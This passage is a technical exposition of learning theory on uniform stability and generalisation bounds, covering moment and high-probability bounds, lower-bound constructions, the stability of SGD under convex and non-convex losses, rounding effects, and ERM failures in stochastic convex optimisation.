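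Each gᵢ splits into its average given zᵢ and a remainder hᵢ, which contains the interactions between examples. Each average depends on zᵢ alone, so the averages are independent across examples, and Hoeffding's inequality limits their contribution to the gap to order M√(p/n). To bound the remainders, Bousquet and colleagues group the examples into pairs, then fours, then eights, and at each level average out the influence of the other examples in the same group. Larger groups fluctuate more, but there are fewer of them, and the two effects cancel, so each of the log₂ n levels adds a term of order pγ to the gap.

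### Removing the logarithm

Bousquet and colleagues asked whether the factor log n was necessary. In August 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that it is not. For every p ≥ 2,

$$\|R-\hat R\|_p\le33p\gamma+M\sqrt{\frac{2p}{n}}.$$

They keep the split of each gᵢ into two parts but bound all the interactions at once. They begin with the case in which each example is a fair coin flip with the value +1 or −1. The remainder hᵢ is then the sign of flip i multiplied by a function of the other flips, and that function averages zero. To bound the exponential moment of the sum of the hᵢ, they have to bound the expected value of a product,

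$$E\prod_{i=1}^n(1+\varepsilon_ia_i),$$

where εᵢ is the sign of flip i and aᵢ is a small number that depends on the other signs.

The expected value of the product equals the average number of *fixed points* of a random map, which are the patterns of n signs that the map leaves unchanged. The map sends each pattern to one in which sign i is +1 with probability (1 + aᵢ)/2. If every aᵢ is zero, each of the 2ⁿ patterns is a fixed point with probability 2^(−n), so the average is exactly 1.

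Stability keeps this average small in general. The random map uses the same random thresholds for all patterns, so two different patterns can both be fixed points only if the threshold of every sign on which they differ falls between two nearly equal values of aᵢ. Two patterns that differ in only one sign cannot both be fixed. For patterns that differ in more signs, the probability that both are fixed is small enough to keep the average number of fixed points below 6.5 for every n. This argument does not go through log n levels.

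To extend the result from coin flips to arbitrary data, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen draw a second, independent copy of every example and flip a coin to decide which of the two to use. Once the pairs are fixed, the only remaining randomness is in the n coin flips. The constant for the interactions is 16, which doubles to 32 because replacing an example changes gᵢ by up to 2γ. Raising the constant to 33 covers the error of 2γ from replacing the gap with the average of the gᵢ.

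### The bounds in numbers

The table compares the bounds for M = 1, using the constants in the published proofs and the Markov step above for the last two columns. The first and third bounds limit only how far the population risk exceeds the empirical risk, while the others also limit how far it falls below.

| n | γ | δ | Bousquet and Elisseeff | Chebyshev with the 2018 second moment | Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | Bousquet and colleagues | Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen |
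|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻² | 0.01 | 3.1 | 0.42 | 2.9 | 60 | 4.2 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻³ | 0.01 | 3.0 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 8.5 | 0.42 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 2.2 | 0.12 |

In the first row, γ = 1/n, and the 2002 bound was already of the right order in this case. The newest bound is more than twice as large because its constants are worse. In the second row, γ = 1/√n, the newest bound is again larger than the 2002 bound, and both are vacuous. The third row also has γ = 1/√n, but with a hundred times as much data. From the second row to the third, the 2002 bound hardly changes, while the newest falls by a factor of ten.

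For large n, the stability term is γ√(2n ln(1/δ)) in the 2002 bound and 33e ln(1/δ)γ, or about 90 ln(1/δ)γ, in the newest bound. At δ = 0.01 the newer term is about 413γ, which is smaller than the older term only when n exceeds about 18,500. The newest bound is therefore vacuous at this δ for any γ above 0.0024, even with unlimited data. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's own high-probability statement uses a slightly larger p to cover every δ, and gives 0.16, 6.0 and 0.60 for the first three rows.

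Removing log n makes a large difference in these examples. The factor is 14 for 10,000 training examples and 20 for a million, and the constants are nearly equal in the two proofs. In the third row, removing the factor reduces 8.5 to 0.42.

At δ = 0.01, though, Chebyshev's inequality gives the smallest bound in both rows with γ = 1/√n. Its stability term, 4γ/√δ, is 40γ at this δ and stays below 90 ln(1/δ)γ until δ falls to about one in 60,000. The logarithmic bounds make up for their large constants only when δ is very small, as in the last row, or if someone finds a proof with smaller constants.

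### How much of the bound is unavoidable

The term M/√n is unavoidable in a bound on the gap. An algorithm that always returns the same model has γ = 0, but its training error still fluctuates like any average of n independent losses.

Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, showed that the term γ is unavoidable as well. Their algorithm resembles the lookup table of coin flips, except that it may use its memory only a little. Each input lies on one of 4n² axes, in the positive or negative direction with equal probability, and the correct output is the input itself. The algorithm guesses a point close to zero, shifted by an amount proportional to γ towards the direction it saw on that axis in training. On a training example the shift is in the right direction and lowers the loss. On new data it is right only half the time, so it doesn't help on average.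 To add the sampling term, Liu and Lu make half of the inputs twice as long, so that a training set with too many short inputs has an unusually low loss. With probability at least 3/64, the gap is at least

$$\frac\gamma4+\frac{M}{32\sqrt n}.$$

The remaining question was whether the stability term has to grow with ln(1/δ). Bousquet and colleagues gave an example in which it does, but only for abstract functions gᵢ, not for a learning algorithm. Up to scaling, each gᵢ is the sign of coin flip i multiplied by the sum of the other signs, so the total behaves like the square of the sum of all the signs. That sum reaches order √(pn) with probability of about e^(−p), which makes its square of order pn. However, individual gᵢ can be as large as γn, which is far above M when γ is 1/√n.

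Truncating the losses at M does not repair the example. Dewasurendra (2026) calculates in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* that truncation starts to matter at p ≈ M²/(γ²n), which is also where pγ overtakes M√(p/n), so the example breaks down at the point where it was meant to prove something.

Dewasurendra's own construction, published in August 2026, uses a very large number of coin flips per example instead of one. Each example's features are a long list of independent random signs, and its label is always 0. The algorithm ignores a feature unless around 62.5% of its n training signs are positive, which is far more than chance would suggest. The feature's weight starts to rise at a threshold just below that level and gradually reaches a maximum proportional to pγ. The weight rises by at most γ/2 for each unit increase in the sum of the feature's signs, and replacing one example changes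 that sum by at most 2, so no weight changes by more than γ.

The prediction depends on a maximum over the features. If replacing one training example changes thousands of weights by γ each, the maximum still changes by at most γ, so the algorithm is stable however many features there are. A second, mirrored maximum makes the features' contribution average zero on new data, which keeps the population risk at exactly M/2. Any one feature is extremely unlikely to agree with at least 62.5% of the training examples. With enough features, though, the probability that exactly one does is a little more than e^(−p/2). When that happens, the accidental agreement puts the training loss below the population risk by an amount proportional to pγ.

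By combining such groups of features for many values of p, Dewasurendra obtained a single learning problem in which, for every p from 1 up to a fixed fraction of n,

$$P\Big(R-\hat R\ge c\,\min\big\{M,\ \gamma p+M\sqrt{p/n}\big\}\Big)\ge e^{-p}.$$

With p = ln(1/δ), this is the same expression as in the upper bound. The construction uses a number of features that grows exponentially with n. For 10,000 training examples and γ below M/16, it uses more than 10¹³⁰. Dewasurendra does not claim that every such construction needs so many. Using this many features is legitimate because uniform stability places no limit on the number of features or parameters, which is also why the upper bounds are dimension-free.

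In November, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, proved matching upper and lower bounds for every n, M, γ and p ≥ 1, showing that the largest p-th moment of the gap among all deterministic γ-stable algorithms is of order min{M, γp + M√(p/n)}. The constants in the known bounds differ widely, however. Dewasurendra's construction guarantees a gap of at most about 0.0015pγ from the large deviations, while the upper bound allows 90pγ. By the results above, the largest gap that a γ-stable algorithm can have at δ = 0.01 and large n is between γ/4 and 40γ.

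So nobody can improve the form of the bound using γ and M alone. Dewasurendra lists extra information that could help with a particular training method: the curvature of the loss, stability measured on the actual data distribution, the algorithm's own randomness, or limits on its features. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's November paper uses some of this information. When an algorithm gives some positions in the dataset more weight than others, the paper's bound depends on the root-mean-square sensitivity instead of the largest. If 1% of the positions have a sensitivity of 0.01 and the rest 0.0001, the root-mean-square value is about 0.001, a tenth of the maximum. For randomised algorithms, the bound requires stability only in mean square over the random choices. The resulting guarantee holds for almost every training set but still averages over those choices.

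### Faster rates for the excess risk

When γ is much smaller than M/√n, the sampling term M√(ln(1/δ)/n) dominates, and extra stability does little to reduce the gap. It can still reduce the *excess risk*, which is the trained model's population risk minus that of the best model in the class.

Suppose each example z is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the loss is (w − z)², and the algorithm returns the average of 10,000 examples. The best w is 0.9, with a population risk of 0.09. The training loss typically differs from the population risk by about 0.0024, because the share of ones in the sample is slightly above or below 90%. The excess risk is the squared distance of w from 0.9, which averages 0.000009. Sampling noise shifts the training losses of w = 0.9 and the chosen w almost equally, so it has little effect on the choice between them.

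Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, use this cancellation. They assume a *Bernstein condition*, by which a model w that is nearly as good as the best model w* must also have nearly the same loss on most examples:

$$E\big[(\ell(w,z)-\ell(w^*,z))^2\big]\le B\,\big(R(w)-R(w^*)\big).$$

If the excess risk is x, the noise in comparing the two models is then of order √(Bx/n). An excess risk that comes from this noise satisfies x ≤ √(Bx/n), so x ≤ B/n. The rate improves from 1/√n to 1/n.

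The condition holds when every loss has slope at most G and is strongly convex with constant λ. The squared difference between the losses is at most G²‖w − w*‖², and the excess risk is at least (λ/2)‖w − w*‖², so B = 2G²/λ. For an empirical risk minimiser, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(A(S))-R(w^*)\le c\,\frac{G^2}{\lambda n}\,\ln n\,\ln\frac1\delta.$$

This answered, up to a factor of ln n, a question that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked in 2009. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's November paper removes the ln n. The full benefit requires curvature in the losses themselves. If the curvature comes from a penalty with λ = 1/√n, the formula gives the rate 1/√n again.

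Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy also prove a bound for algorithms with a low training error. For any η > 0,

$$R\le(1+\eta)\hat R+c\Big(1+\frac1\eta\Big)\Big(\gamma\ln n+\frac Mn\Big)\ln\frac1\delta.$$

If the training error is zero, the 1/√n term disappears. But γ must still be small, which rules out a perfect fit to noisy labels, so this bound is mainly useful for data with little noise.

With more assumptions the excess risk can fall even faster. Zhu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n^2)*, measure the stability of the gradient of the loss instead of the loss itself. For a strongly convex problem, the excess risk is at most the squared length of the population risk's gradient divided by 2λ. At the minimum of the training loss the training gradient is zero, so the population gradient consists only of the difference between the two. If that difference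 is of order 1/n, squaring it gives 1/n². For smooth, nonnegative, strongly convex losses with bounded slope, their result for empirical risk minimisers is

$$R(A(S))-R(w^*)\le c\left(\frac{R(w^*)\ln(1/\delta)}{n}+\frac{\ln^2n\,\ln^2(1/\delta)}{n^2}\right),$$

where c now depends on G, λ and the smoothness constant β. The rate is 1/n² only if the best model's risk is itself no larger than about 1/n. In the example with 90% ones, R(w*) is 0.09 for every n, so the first term dominates and the rate is 1/n.

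Earlier proofs of the 1/n² rate used uniform convergence and needed a number of examples proportional to d. Zhu and colleagues instead need n to be at least 16(β/λ)² ln(6/δ). At δ = 0.01 that is about 102(β/λ)², or roughly a million examples when the largest curvature is 100 times the smallest. This condition does not include the number of parameters, although β/λ can grow with it. When there is little noise, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen reach the same rate without strong convexity. They assume that the training loss satisfies a *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, which means the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum.

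## How stable stochastic gradient descent is

The bounds in the previous section need a known value of γ, which the penalised minimisers have only if the algorithm finds the exact minimum of its objective. People usually train large models with SGD and stop after some number of steps, whether or not they have reached a minimum. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, worked out γ for SGD itself by following it step by step. Their proof doesn't require SGD to reach a minimum, or the minimum to be unique. It also covers repeated passes over the data, whereas earlier guarantees for SGD needed a fresh example at every step and so held for only one pass.

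### Two runs that differ in one example

In symbols, step t of SGD is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\alpha_t\nabla\ell(w_t,z_{i_t}),$$

where i_t is the position of the example drawn at random for that step. Take two training sets that differ only at position i, and run SGD on both from the same starting weights, drawing the same positions in the same order. Let D_t be the distance between the two weight vectors after t steps. The slope of the loss is at most G, so the losses of the two final models differ by at most G·D_T at any test point. For a randomised algorithm, γ compares losses averaged over the algorithm's random choices, so G times the average of D_T is a bound on γ.

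The distance between the two runs stays at zero until SGD first draws position i, which each step does with probability 1/n. When a step draws that position, the two runs use different examples and may move in opposite directions, each by at most α_tG, so the distance grows by at most 2α_tG.

The remaining steps use examples that both training sets contain. The runs can still move differently, because the same example can have a different gradient at each run's current point. Whether this drives them apart depends on the shape of the loss. Suppose the model has one weight and the loss is a bowl, βw²/2. The gradient is βw, so a step of size α multiplies the weight by 1 − αβ and the distance between the runs by |1 − αβ|. The runs approach each other if α is below 2/β and separate if it is above. If the loss is a dome, −βw²/2, the factor is 1 + αβ and the runs separate at any step size.

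The same limits hold with any number of weights, for losses with smoothness constant β:

| Shape of the loss | Step size | Largest factor for the distance in a shared step |
|---|---|---|
| any | any | 1 + αβ |
| convex | at most 2/β | 1 |
| strongly convex with constant μ | at most 1/β | 1 − αμ |

The general factor follows directly from smoothness. The gradients at two points a distance D apart differ by at most βD, so the step adds at most αβD to the distance. For a convex loss, let u be the difference between the two weight vectors and g the difference between the two gradients. Convexity and smoothness together imply that g·u ≥ ‖g‖²/β. The squared distance after the step is therefore

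$$\|u-\alpha g\|^2=\|u\|^2-2\alpha\,g\cdot u+\alpha^2\|g\|^2\le\|u\|^2-\alpha\Big(\frac2\beta-\alpha\Big)\|g\|^2,$$

which is no larger than ‖u‖² as long as α is at most 2/β. The number of weights plays no part in any of this, although G and β may grow with it.

### Convex losses

If the loss is convex and no step exceeds 2/β, shared steps never push the runs apart. The distance grows only when SGD draws position i, which happens once in n steps on average, so

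$$E[D_{t+1}]\le E[D_t]+\frac{2\alpha_tG}{n}.$$

Adding up the T steps and multiplying by G gives the 2016 formula quoted earlier for the average gap, now as a bound on γ:

$$\gamma\le\frac{2G^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\alpha_t.$$

The result is the same if SGD shuffles the examples and goes through them in the shuffled order, since it then draws position i exactly once per pass.

With a constant step size α and k passes over n examples, the step sizes add up to αkn. The n cancels, leaving γ ≤ 2G²αk. For G = 1, α = 0.1 and ten passes, the bound is 2 for any n, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. With one pass and steps of 1/√n, the step sizes add up to √n, so the bound for G = 1 is 2/√n, or about 0.009 for 50,000 examples.

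Hardt and colleagues proved their results only for the average generalisation gap. The high-probability bounds from the previous section extend them to almost every training set, with the gap still averaged over SGD's random choices.

A simple example attains the bound of 2. Suppose the model is a single weight w, each example z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the loss is −zw. This loss is convex with slope 1, and it has no curvature, so every step size is allowed. Each step adds α_t·z to the weight. If position i holds +1 in one training set and −1 in the other, every draw of that position adds exactly 2α_t to the distance between the runs. Shared steps leave the distance unchanged, so the bound on γ is exact.

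The average gap in this example is half as large. The average loss on new data is zero, because z is as often positive as negative. On the training data, the weight drifts towards whichever sign is more common, so the training loss averages −(1/n)Σα_t. With a step of 0.1 and ten passes, the average gap is 1 for any number of examples, although the model has only one parameter.

In *Stability of SGD* (2021), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, who are not the group behind the random-label experiments, proved a lower bound of (G/2n)Σα_t for smooth convex losses. With G = 1 this is a quarter of the upper bound. The loss in their proof is curved in every direction except the one in which the differing example pushes the weights, so the curvature doesn't pull the two runs back together. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (2020) showed that SGD can be inherently less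 stable than this if the loss has kinks.

### Balancing stability against fit

The most stable choice is not to train at all, so the bound on γ has to be combined with a bound on the training loss. Let B be the distance from the starting weights to the minimum of the training loss. Hardt and colleagues use the average of the weights over the whole run as the final model, which halves the stability bound for a constant step to αTG²/n. A classical result limits how far this average model's training loss is above the minimum, on average over SGD's choices:

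$$\frac{B^2}{2\alpha T}+\frac{\alpha G^2}{2}.$$

The total step length αT makes the first term smaller but the stability bound larger. With the best α, the model's population risk exceeds that of the best model, on average, by at most

$$\frac{BG}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac nT+2}.$$

For B = 5, G = 1 and 50,000 examples, this is 0.039 after one pass and approaches 0.032 as the number of passes grows. Repeated passes do no harm here only because the best step size shrinks, from about 0.013 for one pass to 0.00016 for a hundred. The total step length changes much less, from about 650 to 790. So in these bounds, a long training run is one with a large total step length. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps does not change the stability bound.

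### Strongly convex losses

If the loss is strongly convex with constant μ, each shared step of size α pulls the runs together by a factor of 1 − αμ. The recursion becomes

$$E[D_{t+1}]\le(1-\alpha\mu)E[D_t]+\frac{2\alpha G}{n}.$$

The distance stops growing once the pull, αμD, balances the average push, 2αG/n. This happens at D = 2G/(μn), so

$$\gamma\le\frac{2G^2}{\mu n}$$

for any number of steps and any constant step size up to 1/β. It is the same value that the exact minimiser of a penalised objective has, with μ in place of the penalty strength λ. For G = 1, μ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.02, and SGD can run forever without exceeding it. With a step of 0.1, the distance levels off after a few thousand steps, since the pull works on a timescale of 1/(αμ) = 1,000 steps.

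The slope of a strongly convex loss grows without limit away from its minimum, so no finite G bounds it for all weights. Hardt and colleagues keep the weights inside a ball by moving them back to its edge whenever a step takes them outside, and G is the largest slope inside the ball. If the curvature comes from a penalty of strength λ, and the unpenalised loss is nonnegative and equals 1 at w = 0, the minimum lies within √(2/λ) of zero, so the ball can have that radius. The penalty's slope inside it is at most √(2λ), which for λ = 0.01 raises G from 1 to 1.14 and the bound from 0.02 to 0.026.

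The step size matters more. With steps of 1/(μt), a common choice for such losses, the early steps are too long for the runs to contract, and the bound becomes (2G² + βM)/(μn). If β is 100 in the example above, the extra term alone is 1, which makes the bound vacuous.

Zhang and colleagues proved a lower bound of 1/(16μn), so the dependence on μ and n cannot improve in general. They also showed that the curvature need not come from a strong penalty. For linear models on well-spread data, a penalty of order 1/n⁴ is enough for an average stability of order 1/n.

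### Non-convex losses with shrinking steps

The loss of a neural network is not convex in the weights, so a shared step can multiply the distance by up to 1 + αβ. Over many steps these factors multiply to about e^(βΣα_t), which grows exponentially with the number of steps if the step size is constant. Hardt and colleagues therefore assume that the step size shrinks at least as fast as c/t for a constant c. The factors from step t₀ to step T then multiply to about (T/t₀)^(βc), which grows only as a power of T.

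A difference that enters at the first step has the whole run in which to grow, and the early steps are also the longest. But SGD probably doesn't draw position i early on. The probability that it does so within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. In that case the proof assumes the worst, a change in loss of 1, which requires losses between 0 and 1. Otherwise the runs are still identical at step t₀, and solving the recursion from there gives an average distance of at most

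$$\frac{2G}{\beta(n-1)}\Big(\frac{T}{t_0}\Big)^{\beta c}.$$

Together, the two cases give

$$\gamma\le\frac{t_0}{n}+\frac{2G^2}{\beta(n-1)}\Big(\frac{T}{t_0}\Big)^{\beta c}.$$

We can choose t₀ freely, since it appears only in the proof. A later t₀ makes the first term larger and the second smaller. The best choice is approximately t₀ = (2cG²)^(1/(βc+1))·T^(βc/(βc+1)), which gives

$$\gamma\le\frac{1+1/(\beta c)}{n-1}\,(2cG^2)^{\frac1{\beta c+1}}\,T^{\frac{\beta c}{\beta c+1}}.$$

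The table shows the bound for G = 1, n = 50,000 and T = 500,000, which is ten passes. With G = 1, the total step length is also the furthest the weights can move.

| β | c | Best t₀ | Bound on γ | Passes until the bound reaches 1 | Total step length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 6,250 | 13.7 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 131,000 | 2.9 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.004 | 625,000 | 0.14 |

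The bound depends most on the product βc. If βc is 1, the number of steps can grow almost as fast as n² before the bound becomes vacuous, but if it is 10, the number of steps can grow only almost as fast as n^1.1. A small enough c makes βc small even for a sharply curved loss, but then the weights hardly move. With β = 100 and c = 0.01, ten passes over the data can move the whole weight vector by at most 0.14.

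Steps of c/t are also unusual in practice, because so much of the movement comes at the start. Half of the total step length in the table falls within the first 530 or so of the 500,000 steps. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Optimization with Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Problems* (2022) points out that, with such steps, the upper bound on the size of the training gradient shrinks only like 1/log T. Halving that bound means squaring the number of steps, from 500,000 to 250 billion, so the stability bound cannot be paired with a useful guarantee on training. For homogeneous neural networks, *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) allows step sizes that shrink more slowly, of order 1/√t.

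Full-batch gradient descent uses every example at every step, so a changed example can affect the run from the first step. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for it on non-convex losses. If the starting weights lie on a ridge between two valleys of the loss, changing a single example can change which valley the run ends up in.

### Tightness without convexity

Zhang and colleagues also tried to close the gap between upper and lower bounds for steps of this kind. They built a loss for which γ is at least k^a/(6n), where a = βc is small and k = T/n, the number of passes, is greater than one. They then derived an upper bound of the same form, which is 16G²k^a/n in the version published in 2022. With β = c = 1 and ten passes over 50,000 examples, this would reduce the bound from 0.04 to 0.0032. With β = 100 and c = 0.1, it would be 3.2 million, which is worse than the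 2016 bound of 2.9, though both are useless.

The new upper bound is doubtful, however. In the version for shuffled data, the proof averages over the step at which SGD first draws the differing example, and each step has probability 1/n. For each step, it then bounds the final distance between the runs with an inequality that already includes a factor of 1/n for the chance of drawing that example. But once SGD has drawn the example, the runs can be 2α_tG apart, with no factor of 1/n. The proof therefore seems to count the factor twice, and without the second one the improvement disappears. Neither the 2016 bound nor the new lower bound depends on this argument, but Zhang and colleagues note that the lower bound cannot be compared directly with the 2016 result because their loss is unbounded.

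For constant steps, which are closer to common practice, they proved that no general bound can be good. There is a smooth non-convex loss for which

$$\gamma\ge\frac{e^{aT/2}}{n^2}$$

after more than one pass, where a is now roughly the step size times the curvature. The loss has a direction with downward curvature, like the dome, and the differing example pushes the runs apart along it. Every later step then widens the distance by the same factor. With a = 0.01 and just over one pass through 50,000 examples, the right-hand side is about 10⁹⁹. A loss between 0 and 1 can never change by more than 1, but the example shows that G and β alone give no control over the growth.

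Zhang and colleagues conclude that an analysis of SGD in deep learning needs different conditions. The smoothness condition is questionable for real networks. *Generalization Error Bounds for Deep Neural Networks Trained by SGD* (2022) reports that their sharpest curvature hovers just above 2/α during training. The condition on G is easier to relax, and *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) replaces it with the risks of the models that SGD produces during training.

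### What rounding does to stability

These proofs treat the weights as real numbers, but a computer rounds them. Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, studied smooth convex losses when every update is rounded to a multiple of a grid spacing Δ. Without rounding, the known upper and lower bounds on γ match at order αT/n for both SGD and full-batch gradient descent.

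This no longer holds for full-batch gradient descent when each update is rounded to the nearest grid point. In Shin and Park's example, each data point z is 0 or 1 and the loss is −Gzw, so every step moves the weight by αG times the share of ones, rounded to the grid. If that share is just below a rounding threshold, replacing one 0 with a 1 makes every step longer by Δ. After T steps the two runs are TΔ apart whatever n is, so γ doesn't shrink with more data, as with the majority vote that a single example could reverse. For the worst-case data distribution, about one training set in √n is that close to the threshold, and the average gap is of order T/√n instead of T/n.

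SGD with the same rounding is more stable, because most of its steps don't involve the changed example. Its γ is of order T/n for a model with one weight, but can grow like T²/n when there are more. If the computer instead rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average, stability can depend on the number of weights, d, which it doesn't in exact arithmetic. Shin and Park give a convex problem in which the average gap after a single step grows at least like the fourth root of d once d is large enough, so ten thousand times as many weights would make this lower bound ten times larger.

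### Measuring the distance between real runs

Hardt and colleagues also made the two-run comparison on actual networks. They used convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a recurrent network on the Penn Treebank, a text collection with 929,000 training words. For each pair of runs, they removed a random example from the training set, then made a second version of the set by replacing another random example with the removed one. They trained on both versions with the same random seed and recorded the distance between the two sets of weights in each layer every 100 updates. They also measured training and test error once per pass.

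On CIFAR-10 they trained with a constant step size and without a weight penalty, dropout or data augmentation, so that only SGD would affect stability. Halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap, measured either by classification error or by the loss used in training. The convex bound predicts this proportionality, although the network's loss is not convex.

The distance between the runs grew more slowly than linearly with the number of steps, even where the proof technique allows exponential growth. The worst-case example with a constant step size therefore describes these networks poorly. The distance and the generalisation gap also tended to rise together. The gap could have stayed small at a large distance, because two very different weight vectors can give the same predictions, and in the theory only the losses have to stay close.

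On ImageNet, the runs separated considerably faster when the researchers placed the differing example at the beginning of each pass rather than at the end, as the burn-in argument suggests. In another ImageNet test, model size affected the gap much less than step size did.

These experiments support the account of how one example's influence spreads, but they don't test the theorems' numerical bounds. Hardt and colleagues did not estimate G or β for their networks, and the non-convex theorem does not cover the constant step sizes they used on CIFAR-10. Comparing two runs whose training sets differ in one randomly replaced example is also closer to measuring on-average stability than γ.

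### Does faster training improve generalisation?

The theorems support part of the advice in the paper's title. If SGD reaches a low training loss within a small total step length, on a loss with moderate G and β, the model must on average do nearly as well on new data. This holds for any number of parameters and without an explicit penalty. Stopping early is a form of regularisation because it limits how much any single example can influence the weights.

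Some common training techniques also reduce the quantities in the bounds. Dropout, which sets a random part of each gradient to zero, shortens the steps and so slows the separation. Clipping long gradients limits the separation directly. Weight decay of strength λ, which shrinks the weights at each step, reduces the expansion factor from 1 + αβ to 1 + α(β − λ). Its effect on the bound can be negligible, though, since with β = 100 and λ = 0.001 it only lowers the effective β to 99.999.

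Longer training doesn't have to make generalisation worse. The theorems give only an upper bound on the generalisation gap, so the gap can stay constant while the bound rises. For strongly convex losses the bound itself stops rising, and for convex losses extra passes do no harm if the steps are short enough. Zhang and colleagues remark that, in practice, performance on new data usually doesn't get worse as training continues. The example with loss −zw behaves differently because its training loss has no minimum, so the weight never converges.

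Comparing different models by their training speed is even riskier. Hardt and colleagues propose trying many settings and keeping the one that reaches the lowest training error soonest. They add that justifying this would require lower bounds showing that models which take long to train generalise less well. Two architectures can also have very different values of G and β, so the one that trains faster may have the larger bound. The bound becomes vacuous within three passes when c = 0.1 and β = 100, but only after more than six thousand when c = 1 and β = 1.

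The theorems also do not explain why SGD reaches a low training loss on large networks. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems give no guidance on building a model that trains stably and also reaches a low training error. For convex losses, the classical bound on the training loss provides the missing guarantee. For neural networks, the step sizes that keep the stability bound small give only a very weak guarantee on the training loss, so it has to be measured after training.

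## Convex learning problems where only some algorithms escape the dimension

Theorists can compare algorithms more exactly on convex losses than on neural networks, usually in the setting of *stochastic convex optimisation*. The learner chooses a weight vector w from a ball of radius B in d dimensions. Each example z defines a loss ℓ(w, z) that is convex in w and has slope at most G. The learner sees n examples and wants a small excess risk compared with w*, the best vector in the ball. This setting covers support vector machines and also problems without labels, such as finding the centre of a cloud of points. The loss may have kinks, in which case it has no finite smoothness constant β. In some of these problems, one algorithm needs more examples as d grows while another doesn't.

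### Two algorithms that work in any dimension

One algorithm that works in any dimension minimises the training loss plus a penalty on large weights. By the earlier stability argument, its average excess risk is at most 2GB/√n. SGD that uses each example exactly once also works in any dimension.

The proof for SGD follows the distance to w*. Let g_t be the gradient of the loss on example z_t at the current weights w_t. Moving the weights back to the edge of the ball, if a step leaves it, never takes them further from w*. So

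$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2\le\|w_t-w^*\|^2-2\alpha\,g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*)+\alpha^2G^2.$$

Convexity gives g_t·(w_t − w*) ≥ ℓ(w_t, z_t) − ℓ(w*, z_t). SGD has not seen z_t before step t, so the expected value of the right-hand side is the expected excess risk of w_t. Adding up the n steps, starting from w = 0, gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^nE[R(w_t)]-R(w^*)\le\frac{B^2}{2\alpha n}+\frac{\alpha G^2}{2}.$$

With α = B/(G√n), the right-hand side is GB/√n. Because the losses are convex, this bound also holds for the average of the weight vectors. For G = B = 1 and 10,000 examples, the expected excess risk is at most 0.01, regardless of the number of weights. This is the classical bound on the training loss from the previous section, but it applies to the population risk here because each SGD step uses a new example. The proof uses neither stability nor uniform convergence. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin showed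 in 1983 that no algorithm can beat the rate 1/√n on all such problems.

### Minimisers that fit the data and fail

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built a problem of this kind in which an ERM can fail. The learner has to find the centre of a distribution of points x, but each example hides a random half of the coordinates. With a_i = 1 for a visible coordinate and 0 for a hidden one, the loss is

$$\ell(w;x,a)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^da_i(w_i-x_i)^2}.$$

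Suppose every point x is the origin. The best choice is then w = 0, with a population risk of 0. Any one coordinate is hidden in all n examples with probability 2^(−n). If d is at least 2^n (about a million for n = 20), the chance that at least one coordinate is hidden in all n examples is more than 63%. The vector with a 1 in such a coordinate and 0 elsewhere has a training loss of 0, but its population risk is 1/2, because half of all new examples show the coordinate. This gap also means that uniform convergence fails.

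An ERM could still return w = 0, which fits the data equally well. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore added a small term that makes the minimiser unique. In infinitely many dimensions, that minimiser has a population risk of at least 1/2 for any number of examples, while w = 0 has a risk of 0.01.

Shrinking the ball does not help, because the right radius depends on the distribution, which the learner doesn't know in advance. If every x is the origin, the radius has to go to zero to exclude the misleading vectors. If every x is the unit vector along the first coordinate, the radius has to stay near 1. A penalty with λ = 0.02 works in both cases. It keeps a coordinate's weight at zero if moving it would not reduce the training loss. In the second case, the training loss falls at a rate of about 1/2 as the first weight grows towards 1, so the penalty is too weak to hold that weight back.

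This construction needs d to be exponential in n, so it shows only that an ERM may need about log d examples. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) raised this lower bound to order d. A d-dimensional space has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but it has at least 2^(d/6) directions that are all at least 60 degrees apart. In Feldman's problem, each example is a random list that includes the unit vector in each of these 2^(d/6) directions with probability 1/2. The loss of w is the larger of 1/2 and the largest inner product of w with a vector on the list. If w is one of the unit vectors, its loss is 1 on the lists that include it and 1/2 on the others, so its population risk is 3/4. The origin has the minimum risk, 1/2.

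If n is at most d/6, then with probability above 1/2 some direction is on none of the n lists. That direction has the lowest possible training loss, so an ERM may return it and have an excess risk of 1/4. For 10,000 examples this takes 60,000 weights, compared with 2^10,000 in the earlier construction. Feldman proved similar results for smooth losses, with an excess risk of 1/128, and for training with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

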